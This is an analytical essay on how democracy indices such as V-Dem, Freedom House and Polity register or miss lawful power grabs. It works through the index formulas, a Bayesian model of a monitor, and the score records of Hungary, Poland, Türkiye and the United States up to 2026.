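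A voter might value the incumbent's policies at 25 points more than the opposition's and expect to lose 100 points if he turns out to be an autocrat. She should replace him only if she thinks the chance of that is above 25 percent. Below that figure, keeping him is reasonable, even though some voters who reason this way will be keeping an autocrat. This assumes that an ordinary reformer and a would-be autocrat would both pass the reform, and that it may be too late to remove the incumbent once his intentions are clear.

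In their review of recent theories, Grillo et al. classify Luo and Przeworski's model as electoral manipulation and Chiopris and colleagues' model as aggrandizement. In both, voters are the check on the incumbent. In other models, the check is other institutions or politicians, so a result about voters may not apply to a court or an opposition party that is better informed than voters.

### Five reforms and one monitor

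Suppose an outside monitor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new leader seeks entrenchment. Suppose also that a leader of that kind has a 60 percent chance of passing each lawful reform on a list, while an ordinary leader has a 40 percent chance. The monitor's odds that the leader seeks entrenchment start at 1 to 9, and each reform the leader passes should multiply them by 1.5, the ratio of 60 to 40.

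One reform raises the probability to about 14 percent, too low to prompt a monitor who, like the voter above, acts at 25 percent. If the reforms are independent for each type of leader, the second raises the figure to 20 percent, the third to 27 and the fifth to about 46. A monitor who started from 10 percent for every reform would reach 14 percent five times and never raise an alarm. Freedom House's rule of starting from last year's score helps only partly, because a reform too weak to change the score in its own year may not count toward the next year's score either.

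The figure of 46 percent depends heavily on treating the five reforms as independent evidence. If a coalition had agreed on all five before the election, so that any leader who passed the first would pass the rest, the last four would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 14 percent. If each later reform is only 1.1 times as likely from a leader who seeks entrenchment as from an ordinary leader, once the monitor knows about the first, the five together raise the probability to about 20 percent. Dependence can also make the evidence stronger. If ordinary leaders often pass one such reform but almost never all five, as in Scheppele's Frankenstate, the combination is stronger evidence than the separate figures imply.

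The monitor also has to count the reforms that the leader could have passed but didn't. With the same 60 and 40 percent chances, if a leader had ten independent opportunities and took five, the monitor's estimate stays at 10 percent. Each reform the leader declines lowers the odds by the same factor as each one he passes raises them. Someone who collects only the suspicious laws will therefore overestimate the danger, as do scholars who study only countries where democracy declined. In practice, it is much harder to list the opportunities a leader declined than the laws he passed.

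Even at 46 percent, the alarm would be wrong slightly more often than right. The result also depends on the starting figure. A monitor who began at 2 percent, because the country was a long-established democracy, would reach only 13 percent after five independent reforms, while one who began at 30 percent would reach 76 percent. This may help explain why people who defend democracy often disagree, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes, about whether there is a threat at all when its methods seem legal and democratic. Carnegie attributes this to differing interpretations and interests, but people who agree on every fact could disagree just as widely if they began with different expectations.

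The likelihood ratio of 1.5 is not fixed either, because the incumbent chooses which reforms to pass. If he knows what monitors look for, he can choose reforms that ordinary leaders pass almost as often. With a ratio of 1.1 per reform, five independent reforms leave the monitor's estimate at 15 percent, and it takes more than twenty to reach the 46 percent that five produced before. Borrowing rules from respected democracies lowers the ratio in this way, if the incumbent can find enough that serve his purpose.

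### The substitution prediction

Together, these models imply that as monitors get better at detecting open abuses, incumbents should shift from actions the monitors watch to actions they do not. Researchers could test this prediction. The table shows what Little and Meng's leader model implies under four changes, assuming that experts lower a country's score when they see more undemocratic action and raise it when they see less.

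| What changes | Open acts | Subtle acts | Incumbent's advantage | Score if experts see only open acts | Score if experts see both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts become stricter and leaders do not change | Same | Same | Same | Falls | Falls |
| Monitoring of open acts improves | Fall | Rise | Shrinks | Rises | Rises |
| Subtle methods become cheaper | Fall | Rise | Grows | Rises | Falls |
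| Monitoring improves and subtle methods become cheaper | Fall | Rise | Could stay the same | Rises | Could stay the same |

The third row is the worst case for anyone who relies on an index, because the incumbent becomes harder to remove while the score from experts who see only open acts improves. In the fourth row, incumbents keep winning at the same rate even though their methods have changed completely. The model predicts fewer open abuses, but where party bans and cancelled elections were already rare, the fall would be too small to see. Flat observable indicators therefore fit both a country where nothing has happened and one where subtle methods have replaced open ones.

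The methods of ending democracies have changed before. Little and Meng cite the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that executive takeovers, as opposed to military coups, accounted for about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and, more recently, about 90 percent. They point out that a change in method does not mean that more democracies are breaking down overall.

Little and Meng doubt that substitution explains recent trends. A higher penalty for reported abuses should reduce the total number of abuses, and they see little evidence that penalties have risen recently. Varol's account of growing foreign pressure mostly concerns the decades after the Cold War. If subtle methods had become more effective, incumbents should be winning more often and by larger margins, but Little and Meng find that they are not. The two changes could cancel out, but the fall in expert scores would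 still need explaining. In the abstract of a 2023 preprint, Little and Meng called changing coder bias the simplest explanation. In the published article, they claim only that it probably accounts for some of the gap.

Little and Meng's best argument is the one about election results, because leaders conceal power grabs in order to win. But an incumbent's vote depends on how well he governs as well as on how far he has tilted the rules, so steady results don't rule out more tilting. Suppose he once won 52 percent fairly and now wins 52 percent with 48 percent real support and 4 points from captured media and selective audits. Little and Meng acknowledge this possibility and know of no evidence for it. *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their reply to critics, adds another possibility, that leaders do attack institutions more often but voters punish them for it, which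 would also leave turnover flat.

The models cannot show which of these explanations is right, because each explanation depends on at least one quantity that nobody has measured, such as the number of subtle acts, the shared error of the experts or an incumbent's support under fair rules. A modeler who can set these values freely can fit any flat series. If supporters of the substitution theory count every quiet year as a sign of successful concealment, the theory becomes impossible to refute.

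Testing for substitution requires a record of subtle acts that does not depend on the experts or on publicity, such as a full list of tax audits with the owners' political donations, or of license applications with their outcomes. If incumbents switch to subtler acts when monitoring of open abuses improves, audits and refusals should then fall more heavily on opponents in countries where it improved than in countries where it did not. If only the monitoring had changed, and not incumbents' behavior, there would be no such shift. The incumbent's own administration usually holds these records, which makes the test difficult.

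## How the indices are built and where a lawful power grab can drop out

Governments seldom publish the audit and license records that would reveal a bias against opponents, so most outsiders judging whether an administration has turned partisan rely on country experts. V-Dem asks its experts one question about this, which Our World in Data's *Rigorous and impartial public administration* (2025) reproduces: "Are public officials rigorous and impartial in the performance of their duties?" V-Dem instructs them to consider how far officials obey the law and treat like cases alike, and how far they act arbitrarily or out of nepotism, cronyism or discrimination. Answers run from 0, where officials do not respect the law, to 4, where they generally do and biased administration is very limited.

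This public administration item comes closer than any other in the LDI to describing a captured tax office or licensing agency. How much such a capture affects the headline score depends on how the experts' answers to the item are converted into that score.

### How five answers become one score

The item belongs to a survey on civil liberty that V-Dem sends to specialists. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.1 experts for each survey and country in the latest round, just above the target of five. About 85 percent are academics, and roughly two thirds are citizens or residents of the country they score. They work alone and state how confident they are in each answer. V-Dem keeps their names secret because a repressive government might punish them. Some countries have fewer than five experts, and *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and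 colleagues, 2025) strongly advises against using scores based on three or fewer.

Experts who agree about the facts can still choose different answers, because one person's "mostly" may be another's "generally". V-Dem corrects for this with a statistical model from a family first used in educational testing. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, assume that a country has a true level of, say, impartial administration on a continuous scale, and that each expert perceives it with some error:

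perceived level = true level + expert's error

Each expert also sets their own boundaries between the answer categories and picks the category that contains the level they perceive. Suppose the true level is 0.8 and two experts perceive it correctly. A strict expert with a boundary of 1.0 between 3 and 4 answers 3, while a lenient one with a boundary of 0.5 answers 4. The plain average is 3.5, but it could change if V-Dem replaced one of them, even if nothing in the country had changed.

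The model estimates the boundaries from where experts agree and disagree. This requires experts who have judged the same cases, so V-Dem asks some to score a second country and many to rate short descriptions of invented countries. The model also estimates how reliable each expert is and gives less weight to erratic ones. It produces a score, usually between −5 and 5, and a range that should contain the true value with 68 percent probability.

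The model can adjust for differences between strict and lenient experts and still miss a small decline. If impartiality in the example slips from 0.8 to 0.6, neither expert has a boundary between those values, so both repeat last year's answers and the score stays the same. At 0.4 the lenient expert would switch from 4 to 3, but the strict expert's answer still would not change. With five experts, a small decline is more likely to cross at least one expert's boundary.

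However, one expert's change of mind does not move the score far. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who are members of the V-Dem team, write in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that an item's score is unlikely to fall much unless most of the country's experts lower their answers. As they point out, this protects the score against a few pessimists, but it also limits the effect of a specialist who hears of partisan audits before the others do.

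V-Dem's method can also miss slow change. Pemstein and colleagues consider it self-evident that experts judge whole stretches of time rather than each year separately, and V-Dem's software lets experts drag a single answer across many years. This works well when a country changes abruptly, as in a coup followed by a decade of military rule. But when an incumbent replaces a few inspectors every year, an expert has no obvious year in which to change the answer.

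### From one item to the Liberal Democracy Index

V-Dem combines related items into components. The public administration item is one of 14 in a component called equality before the law and individual liberty. The others cover predictable enforcement of the law, access to justice, property rights, religious freedom, freedom of movement, forced labor, torture and political killings. Some of these topics have separate items for men and women. V-Dem combines the 14 items by factor analysis, which estimates the underlying condition they share, and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1.

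Because the technique estimates what the items have in common, it treats a change in a single item largely as peculiar to that item. For a rough calculation, suppose the component is at 0.90 and all 14 items count equally, which is a simplification. If the public administration score drops by one full unit on the scale from −5 to 5 and the other scores don't change, the component falls by about 0.013. The same drop would lower a component at 0.50 by more than twice as much, because the conversion to the 0 to 1 scale compresses changes near the ends. The component is therefore least sensitive in the countries where people most expect officials to be impartial.

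The liberal component, *L*, is then the simple average of the equality component and the components for judicial and legislative constraints on the executive. Coppedge and colleagues regard the three as partial substitutes, so strong courts can make up for weak administration. This is reasonable where citizens can still challenge a biased tax office before an independent judge, but less reasonable where few victims could prove the bias.

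The LDI joins *L* to the EDI. The codebook and the methodology paper give the same formula:

LDI = 0.25 × EDI^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × EDI^1.585 × L

Half the weight goes to the two parts separately and half to their product, so a country can reach a high score only if it does well on both. V-Dem chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component would have an LDI of exactly 0.5. The exponent also makes the liberal component count for less in weaker democracies.

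Consider a country with an EDI of 0.85 and a score of 0.90 on each of the three liberal components. Since 0.85 to the power 1.585 is 0.773, its LDI is 0.193 + 0.225 + 0.348, or about 0.77. If the equality component falls to 0.75, *L*, the average of the three components, falls to 0.85, and the LDI falls to about 0.73. The EDI does not change, because neither *L* nor any of its components enters it.

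The table compares this with other changes to the same country. In the free expression row, the country has full marks for suffrage and elected officials and about 0.91 on each of the other three parts of the EDI.

| Change | EDI | Liberal component (L) | LDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.766 |
| Public administration item falls by one unit, alone | 0.850 | 0.896 | 0.763 |
| Equality component falls by 0.15 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.734 |
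| Freedom of expression falls by 0.15 | 0.769 | 0.900 | 0.686 |
| Liberal component falls by half | 0.850 | 0.450 | 0.480 |

A fall of 0.15 in freedom of expression lowers the LDI about two and a half times as much as the same fall in the equality component. Half of the EDI comes from multiplying its five parts together, so a low score on one reduces what the others contribute, which doesn't happen in the liberal component.

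The loss of 0.03 in the third row is also more than a partisan tax office could cause by itself. With equal weights, the public administration item would have to drop by 8.5 units, nearly the whole length of its scale, to lower the component by 0.15. Experts would have to mark down several related items as well, such as access to justice and predictable enforcement. The third row therefore represents a broad decline in the rule of law, and the second row, with a loss of 0.003, is closer to what an incumbent would cause by corrupting the administration alone.

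Coppedge and colleagues defend their formula for the EDI by noting that several alternatives produce scores that correlate with theirs at 0.94 or higher, because most of the items rise and fall together. This is reassuring for comparisons across all countries and years, but less so for lawful entrenchment, where an incumbent damages some institutions and leaves others alone, so the items no longer move together.

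### Four places where the signal fades

A lawful power grab can drop out of the scores because of the choice of questions, the averaging, the timing of the election items, or the way V-Dem publishes and revises its scores.

For the public administration item, experts rate whether officials who handle "the cases of ordinary people" *generally* obey the law. That phrase does not describe a taxpayer like Türkiye's Doğan media group. If a tax office conducts 200,000 audits a year and uses 400 of them to punish opposition donors, it still treats 99.8 percent of its cases properly, and an expert who knew this could truthfully give the top answer. Yet 400 audits may be enough to frighten most large donors. The item is much better suited to detecting bias that affects many people, such as a welfare office that favors governing-party districts.

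V-Dem asks about some of the things that this item leaves out, but not all of the answers count toward the LDI. Its dataset has 531 indicators of democracy, including whether parties must disclose campaign donations and whether officials are appointed for merit or for political connections. Neither of these is used in the LDI, although staffing changes can precede selective prosecution. Coppedge and colleagues left out many such items to keep the indices simple and distinct from one another, and they also treat measuring democracy as separate from measuring good governance. Both choices are defensible for a general index, but they mean that V-Dem may have recorded warning signs of a power grab in indicators that few people look at.

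Averaging hides a lawful power grab more than it hides ordinary repression. A military government that seizes power is likely to torture, kill and restrict movement as well as politicize the administration, so its scores fall on many of the 14 items. An incumbent who relies on audits and appointments doesn't need torture or forced labor, and his good scores on those items keep the component's score from falling as far.

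Election items have a different weakness because experts score most of them only for the date of a national election. These items make up the EDI's clean elections component, which covers matters such as the voter registry, vote buying and government intimidation. Between elections, the component keeps its last score under the codebook's rules. If an incumbent wins in 2026 and purges the voter registry in 2027, the component will not reflect the purge until the next national election, which may be four or five years away and which the purge may help him win.

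Nord and colleagues report that the electoral components of the American scores stayed stable in 2025, while Congress's constraints on the president weakened sharply. The United States held no national election that year, so the rule carried the clean elections score over from 2024. The stability is therefore little evidence of how a vote held in 2025 would have gone. The EDI can still change between elections, because freedom of expression and most of freedom of association are scored every year.

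A change late in the year also has less effect on that year's scores for the other items. Experts may enter the exact date of a change, and V-Dem then weights each score by the number of days it applied. If a country's LDI falls by 0.10 on October 1, the average for that year falls by only about 0.025. The full drop appears in the next year's score, which V-Dem publishes in the March after that year ends, about 17 months after the event.

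V-Dem also recalculates its entire dataset every year, which corrects earlier scores. V-Dem's *Download the data* warns that comparing index values from different versions can mislead. Suppose last year's release gave a country 0.80 and this year's gives it 0.77. That looks like a fall of 0.03, but if the new release also lowered last year's figure to 0.78, the fall is only 0.01. Revision can also reveal a decline in years that looked flat when the scores came out. Revised scores serve historians well, but a donor who had to decide in a given year had only that year's release. Forecasters who want an honest test also have to train on the scores available at the time.

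Even a change that survives all this may be too small to tell from measurement error. V-Dem treats a difference as real when the ranges around the two scores do not overlap. The fall of 0.03 in the worked example would pass only if each range extended no more than about 0.016 on either side of its score. Knutsen and colleagues found it hard to see any global trend in one-year changes to the EDI. Changes over ten years were much clearer, but an incumbent can do a lot in that time. From 2012 to 2022, the index fell by a clearly discernible amount in 32 countries and rose by one in 11.

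### Why an episode may never begin

V-Dem's annual reports rank countries mostly by the LDI but date autocratization episodes on the EDI, with a method called Episodes of Regime Transformation. A decline counts as an episode if the EDI falls by at least 0.01 in a single year and at least 0.10 in total. The episode ends when the EDI rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over several, or when five years pass without a further fall of 0.01.

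Without such thresholds, the list would fill up with countries whose scores had only fluctuated slightly. But the thresholds favor an incumbent who moves slowly. If the EDI fell by 0.008 every year for 15 years, it would lose 0.12 in total, but no episode would ever start.

The size of the thresholds hardly matters when erosion is confined to the administration. Even the drop in the LDI from 0.77 to 0.48 in the last row of the table leaves the EDI at 0.85 and would not put the country on the list of autocratizers.

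A real country is unlikely to follow that path for long, because incumbents want control of the administration in order to use it. When tax inspectors target newspaper owners, experts can lower the country's scores on the EDI's items for media bias and self-censorship. When a registry office delays an opposition party's papers, they can lower the score for barriers to parties, and the EDI has similar items for civic groups. So the gap mostly affects the period after an incumbent gains control and before they use it against the press or rival parties. That may be a year or two, or much longer if the threat alone keeps people quiet. It is also when a court or an opposition party has the best chance of stopping the incumbent.

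### Rules on paper and conduct in practice

Coppedge and colleagues, who designed V-Dem, share some of Scheppele's distrust of checklists of laws. Where they measure both law and practice, they base their indices mainly on practice, to capture what happens on the ground.

A country can do well on two components of V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) by having the right rules. The suffrage score records only who has the legal right to vote, so it does not fall when a registration office turns away poor voters. The elected officials score counts even sham elections as elections. V-Dem therefore gives each of these components half as much weight as the others in the additive part of the formula.

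Other indices group their questions differently. The Sustainable Governance Indicators (SGI), which compare mostly wealthy countries, put questions about how elections actually run under a separate heading, "De facto". That makes it easier to see where law and practice diverge. In the *Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook v6*, an older edition from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, "Impartial Administration" is one of five main headings, alongside representative government and fundamental rights. Bias in the administration would therefore affect a separate score, rather than a component that also covers torture and freedom of movement.

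Selective prosecution can raise a government's score even when a survey question asks about practice. The anti-corruption group Transparency International describes an expert survey that asks how far officeholders who abuse their positions face prosecution or penalties. A government that jails its corrupt predecessors but protects its own ministers gives experts a reason to raise its score on that question. A careful expert would consider who had escaped prosecution, but the wording doesn't require it.

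The best defense of items on practice is that experts don't have to judge a law's purpose to answer them. When Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges, a checklist could record only the new age, which would be normal in many democracies. An expert on the courts could wait to see whether judges in politically important cases began to rule as the government wished. On the public administration item, an expert who hears from accountants that only opposition donors get audited can likewise lower the score without knowing whether the cause is a new regulation, a new director or a phone call.

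Knutsen and colleagues add that no set of purely observable indicators covers everything in a broad idea of democracy, and that this matters most when would-be autocrats know how to abuse formal institutions. They also point out that supposedly objective measures depend on judgment. Counting jailed journalists, for example, means deciding who is a journalist and whether a tax evasion charge was genuine. V-Dem's questions are narrow and come with defined answers, so an expert's general pessimism about democracy would affect a rating only if it carried over to something specific, such as vote buying.

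This is a strong reply to anyone who would replace the experts with counts of arrests and closures, but it assumes that the experts talk to someone who can see the practice. Coppedge and colleagues argue that a secretive government can hide its economic figures but not an election, and that it can hardly keep anything that tilts the result completely hidden. Their argument is convincing for ballot-box stuffing and press censorship, but less convincing for tax audits, where no single taxpayer sees the pattern.

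V-Dem publishes every item with its margin of error, so anyone who wants early warning of a captured administration can look at the public administration item directly. A one-unit drop is easy to see there, but it would move the LDI by only 0.003. The item is noisier than the index, however, because it rests on about five people's answers to one question. A single resignation from the panel can shift it, so a reader would need to see the fall continue for a second or third year before treating it as more than a change in the panel.

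## Country records: when scores moved in Hungary, Poland, Türkiye and the United States

Scholars have documented which lawful steps incumbents took in Hungary, Poland, Türkiye and the United States, and when. Comparing those dates with changes in the scores gives some idea of how soon experts detect lawful entrenchment, and which kinds they detect first.

V-Dem's 2026 report is its tenth annual edition, so the first appeared only in 2017, which limits the comparison. V-Dem's data now show a decline in Hungary from 2010 onward, but V-Dem published no annual reports when that decline began, and the experts who scored those years had some hindsight. Poland and the United States are better tests because V-Dem was reporting every year while most of the events took place.

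| Country | Main lawful steps | V-Dem's record | Another index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2010–2011: constitutional court, media laws, constitution, election law | Decline from 2010; electoral autocracy from 2018 | Polity: full democracy through 2018, its last year |
| Poland | 2015–2018: Constitutional Tribunal, judicial council, Supreme Court | Decline from 2015; recovery after the 2023 election | Polity: full democracy through 2018 |
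| Türkiye | 2010 and 2014: court changes; 2016–2017: emergency decrees, new presidential system | Gradual decline, steep after about 2012 | Freedom House: "not free" from its 2018 edition |
| United States | 2025: executive orders, dismissals, staff cuts | Small fall in 2024, very large one in 2025 | Freedom House: 81 out of 100 for 2025, down from above 90 a decade earlier |

### Hungary

In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won just over half the vote and two thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution on its own. That year parliament changed how it nominated constitutional judges, narrowed the court's power to review budget laws and passed the media laws. It adopted a new constitution in April 2011, and in December an election law cut the number of seats and redrew the districts. In *Autocratic Legalism and the Measures of Democracy*, Rohlfing and Wind (2022) count nine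 times that the government amended the constitution in its own favor.

The later steps were harder to see. From 2013 the Hungarian government wore down critical civic groups by repeatedly changing bureaucratic rules and deadlines, and the European Union acted only against the much more conspicuous 2017 law on foreign-funded groups. At the news sites Index and Origo, government-friendly editors and journalists replaced critical ones, but the sites stayed online.

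In V-Dem's current data, Hungary was a liberal democracy when Orbán took office and became an electoral autocracy in 2018. Its Liberal Democracy Index score was 0.45 lower in 2025 than in 2009, the largest fall among the countries that Nord and colleagues list as still autocratizing. V-Dem dated the change to 2018 in a later recalculation. It first announced that Hungary was no longer a democracy in its March 2020 report, which covered 2019. By then the constitution and the election law were more than eight years old.

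Freedom House moved Hungary from "free" to "partly free" in its 2019 edition, which covered 2018. For that year, Polity still classed the country as a full democracy, while another index classed it as an autocracy.

In April 2026 Hungarian voters removed Fidesz from office after sixteen years. Lorinc Redei, a University of Texas professor who grew up in Hungary, attributes the result to falling living standards, high inflation and terrible hospital conditions (quoted in Langfitt 2026, *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*). He concludes that a government can still lose if enough of the public turns against it.

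Orbán's defeat contradicts the view that lawful entrenchment had made him irremovable. McGee's *Autocratic legalism* argued that this kind of rule eventually leaves the opposition with little hope of dislodging the incumbent. Its two examples were Hungary and Poland, and the incumbents in both countries have now lost. The defeat is easier to reconcile with V-Dem's label, which allows for real elections on an unfair field. If captured media and friendly election rules give an incumbent four points, he survives with 47 percent real support and loses with 44. The defeat shows that Orbán's advantage was too small to offset the opposition's lead, but it cannot show that he had no advantage.

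An election defeat does not restore the institutions, either. Orbán protected his appointees with long terms and supermajority rules, so the judicial and administrative parts of Hungary's LDI may recover more slowly than the electoral parts. Poland has already experienced something similar.

### Poland

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won the 2015 election without the two-thirds majority that Fidesz had, so it could not rewrite the constitution. According to McGee, it instead passed a series of ordinary laws that changed how the constitution worked in practice. The first, in 2015 and 2016, dealt with the Constitutional Tribunal. Once the tribunal had friendly judges, it approved what the government passed. In 2017 and 2018, further laws gave parliament control over the council that nominates judges and lowered the retirement age at the Supreme Court.

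The captured tribunal also helped PiS change policy. When the party failed to tighten the abortion law in parliament, it referred the matter to the tribunal, which imposed a near-total ban in October 2020 through what was formally a court's review of a statute.

V-Dem's experts picked up the Polish changes quickly. Its 2021 report, five years after the first tribunal laws, ranked Poland first in the world among autocratizing countries and Hungary second. Experts on Poland were unlikely to miss the changes, which were fast and very public. They brought large crowds into the streets and drew frequent commentary from Polish law professors.

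Rohlfing and Wind use Hungary and Poland to argue that most indices capture legalist tools poorly. They criticize Polity's definition of democracy, which treats the rule of law, checks and balances and press freedom as results of democracy, or as forms it can take. Polity therefore does not score them separately. If a government attacks them but keeps holding elections, there is little for Polity to record.

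Their complaint about Freedom House concerns averaging in *Nations in Transit*, its index of 29 countries in Central Europe and Central Asia, not in *Freedom in the World*. *Nations in Transit* rates seven areas from 1 to 7 and takes the simple average. The top category, "consolidated democracy", covers every average above 5, which makes it twice as wide as the others. If a country scores 6 in every area and its judicial score alone falls to 2, its average is 5.43 and it remains a consolidated democracy.

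Rohlfing and Wind rate V-Dem best of the three indices and say that it was the first to warn about both countries. I would accept the ranking for Poland, but the claim is weaker for Hungary because V-Dem assigned its early scores retrospectively. Rohlfing and Wind are also too generous about V-Dem's method. They write that a few critical observations can move a score in its statistical model, but a score barely shifts when one or two experts change their answers. V-Dem averages as the other indices do. Its advantage over them is that it publishes every item separately, which helps only people who look at the items.

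Rohlfing and Wind also worry that an index sensitive enough to catch the first lawful steps of a power grab may count every setback as autocratization. Lowering the retirement age for judges, for example, is not always a sign of wider democratic decline.

Rohlfing and Wind's practical concern is the European Union. The European Commission consulted Freedom House for its rule-of-law reports, and they think a less sensitive index helped the Commission delay. This is the least convincing part of their argument. By 2021 the European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights had both ruled against parts of the Polish court reforms, and Rohlfing and Wind themselves call EU leaders' response weak and timid. Governments that would not act on those rulings would probably not have acted on a lower score. Rohlfing and Wind partly concede this when they write that the biggest obstacle was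 disagreement among national leaders over criteria.

An opposition coalition under Donald Tusk won the 2023 election, and Poland's LDI rose by 0.23 between 2022 and 2025. Press freedom and the independence of the high courts were among the items that improved. The LDI rose even though much of the PiS court legislation remained in force. The new government could not override the vetoes of a president allied with PiS. Nord and colleagues report that some of the PiS legacy has proved hard to undo and that Poland is still below its 2015 level.

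Either of two explanations would predict a recovery as quick as Poland's. V-Dem asks its experts mainly about practice, which can improve before the statutes do, once ministers stop pressuring judges and editors. But a skeptic could say that the experts simply preferred the new government.

### Türkiye

Türkiye declined slowly for years and then steeply. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party, in government since 2002, made its main lawful changes to the courts in 2010 and 2014. After the failed coup of July 2016, the government used emergency decrees, which the constitution allowed, to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees. In April 2017 voters narrowly approved a switch from a parliamentary system to a strong presidency.

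V-Dem's score for Türkiye fell steeply from about 2012, but Freedom House rated the country "partly free" until its 2018 edition, which covered 2017 and lowered it to "not free". That change came after the purges and the referendum, and four years after the law that put judges under a minister.

Türkiye's record is hard to interpret because lawful steps and open repression happened together. The 2014 law on judges followed within months of the violent response to the 2013 protests, so a fall in the score around then could be due to either. Hungary is a clearer case because its government did not imprison journalists in large numbers or face a coup, yet V-Dem still recorded a fall of 0.45. Legal change without much violence can apparently lower the score a lot, at least when experts have time to study it.

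Türkiye's score has fallen further in total than those of several countries on V-Dem's lists of the biggest declines under way. Türkiye is on neither list because V-Dem's rules end an episode once the score has stopped falling for long enough. In March 2025 Istanbul University annulled the degree of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the city's mayor and Erdoğan's strongest rival. He needed the degree to run for president. Police detained him the next day on corruption charges. This was an easily recognizable case of lawful entrenchment, but Türkiye's score was already so low that it had little room left to fall.

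### The United States in V-Dem's 2026 report

V-Dem gave the United States an LDI of 0.79 in 2023, about 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. The 24 percent fall from 2024 to 2025 is the largest one-year fall in V-Dem's American series, which goes back to 1789. The country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179. The score had already fallen from 0.85 to 0.73 during Donald Trump's first term, and it never fully recovered.

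| Part of the LDI | Earlier score | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberty | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |
| Clean elections | 2024 score | Carried over |

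The score for legislative constraints fell 29 percent, which Nord and colleagues round up to a third. Two items, each scored from 0 to 4, drove the drop. The first measures whether bodies other than the legislature, such as a comptroller general, prosecutor or ombudsman, would question or investigate illegal conduct by the executive, and it fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. The second measures whether Congress itself investigates in practice, and it fell from 3.7 to 2.3. Nord and colleagues also note that Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025 while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters, and that the administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had appropriated.

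The courts held up better. The administration faced more than 600 lawsuits, and judges blocked many of its measures. They did so even though the Supreme Court had ruled that lower courts could not issue nationwide injunctions, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) notes.

Trump dismissed the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies and the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects whistleblowers. He also replaced senior officials at the Justice and Defense Departments and the FBI. An estimated total of more than 300,000 federal employees left during 2025, through layoffs and voluntary exits that the short-lived Department of Government Efficiency initiated. About 70 percent of the lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division left.

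A smaller civil service can be as impartial as a large one, so departures on this scale do not by themselves make an administration partisan. Nobody has published the political views of those who left or of their replacements. The dismissal of inspectors general is stronger evidence of partisanship, because their job was to find abuses. V-Dem's experts lowered the public administration item in the same year, by an amount V-Dem counts as substantial and statistically significant.

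But the item's fall contributed little to the drop in the headline figure. V-Dem's formula allows a rough estimate of each part's contribution. If only the three liberal components had fallen, their average would have dropped from 0.90 to 0.76 and the LDI from 0.79 to about 0.70, using the 2024 figures for Congress and the courts as approximations for 2023. That accounts for 0.09 of the total fall of 0.22. Most of the rest comes from freedom of expression, which lowers the EDI, and the EDI counts in both halves of the formula.

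The decline in freedom of expression also put the United States on V-Dem's list of autocratizing countries, because the list depends only on the EDI. If the clean elections score was 0.9 (my assumption) and suffrage and elected officials had maximum scores, the decline in free expression alone lowered the EDI by about 0.12, just past the threshold of 0.10. If Trump had left the press and universities alone but done everything else, V-Dem would have recorded a serious decline in the LDI but no episode of autocratization.

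Nord and colleagues compare the speed of the American fall with other cases. A drop of the same size took Orbán over four years, Serbia's Aleksandar Vučić eight, and Narendra Modi in India and Erdoğan in Türkiye about a decade each. The comparison is broadly fair, but the index formula somewhat exaggerates the difference. Because it multiplies the electoral and liberal parts, a country that starts high loses more from the same damage. The same fall in the liberal component lowers the overall score nearly 40 percent more for a country with an EDI of 0.87, roughly the American starting point, than for one with an EDI of 0.60. Türkiye and India both started lower than the United States. On the other hand, the American election items could not fall in 2025 because V-Dem had carried them over from 2024.

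### Other readings of the United States

Other raters agree on the direction of the change in the United States but differ on its size. Pew Research Center (2026) looked at three evaluations and found a weakening over the past decade in all of them, with notable declines in 2025. Freedom House gave the country 81 out of 100 for that year, down from more than 90 a decade earlier, according to *U.S. democracy ratings hit new lows as public dissatisfaction grows, report finds* (2026). The Economist Intelligence Unit gave it 7.65 out of 10, a record low that keeps it among the "flawed democracies". Freedom House's score has fallen by a little over a tenth in a decade, while V-Dem's LDI has fallen by a third since before Trump's first term.

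Some of that gap comes from the scoring rules. Freedom House analysts start from last year's score, while V-Dem multiplies its components, so the two organizations could judge the same events the same way and still publish very different declines. The 24 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how much democracy Americans lost.

Polity has no current score. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, launched a democracy meter in 2026, and its assessment is harsher than V-Dem's. Nord and colleagues quote the foundation's conclusion that American democracy is "already collapsing".

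Bright Line Watch's surveys of political scientists show how ratings of US democracy changed between annual index scores. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports an average expert rating of 67 out of 100 in November 2024, 55 in February 2025 and 53 in April 2025, the lowest since the surveys began in 2017. The rating then rose slowly, to 58 over the following winter and 60 in July 2026, recovering half of the lost 14 points before the midterm elections. V-Dem's latest score at that point was for 2025, published in March 2026.

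Bright Line Watch's latest survey wave, from October 3 to 17, 2026, reached 492 political scientists. *U.S. democracy before the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that ratings had stabilized and partly rebounded by then, but that many people feared the federal government would interfere in the vote or Trump would call it stolen.

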